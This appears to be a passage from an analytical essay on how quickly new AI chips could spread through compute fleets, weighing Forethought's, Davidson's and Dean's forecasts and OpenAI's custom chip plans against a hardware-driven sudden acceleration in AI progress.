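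New hardware can spread quickly through a growing fleet. If capacity grows fourfold in a year, three quarters of it is less than a year old at the end of that year. A company that already had contracts for wafers and memory could switch them to a better design, which could then make up much of its fleet within a year of the first deliveries. In Forethought's fastest scenario, rapid software progress comes first, and the resulting AI then finds ways to shorten the delays in chipmaking.

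The order of events in that scenario also gives reason to doubt that chips would start a sudden acceleration. Forethought observes that even if AI automated chip research and software research at the same time, software could drive most of the progress because its improvements take effect sooner. Davidson's best guess in the Open Philanthropy report is that AI would take less than a year to go from matching human professionals at all cognitive work to far surpassing them. Even if AI designed a perfect chip on the first day of that year, a fleet of those chips would arrive about six months later at the earliest.

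Rapid progress would also make specialised chips obsolete sooner. In Dean's forecast, the typical model that AI researchers run shrinks from 10 trillion weights to 2 trillion during 2027. The company also keeps training new versions, so hardwired chips would be out of date almost as soon as they arrived. Programmable chips would still work, but with a balance between memory and arithmetic chosen for much larger models.

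A sudden effect is therefore more likely to come from chips that a company ordered before its AI could do research on its own. OpenAI's first Jalapeños are an example. With a gain of about two times, 300 megawatts of them would raise the output of its late-2026 fleet by only 5 or 6 percent. The 10 gigawatts of custom chips that OpenAI and Broadcom plan to deploy would matter far more, but the companies expect that to take until the end of 2029.
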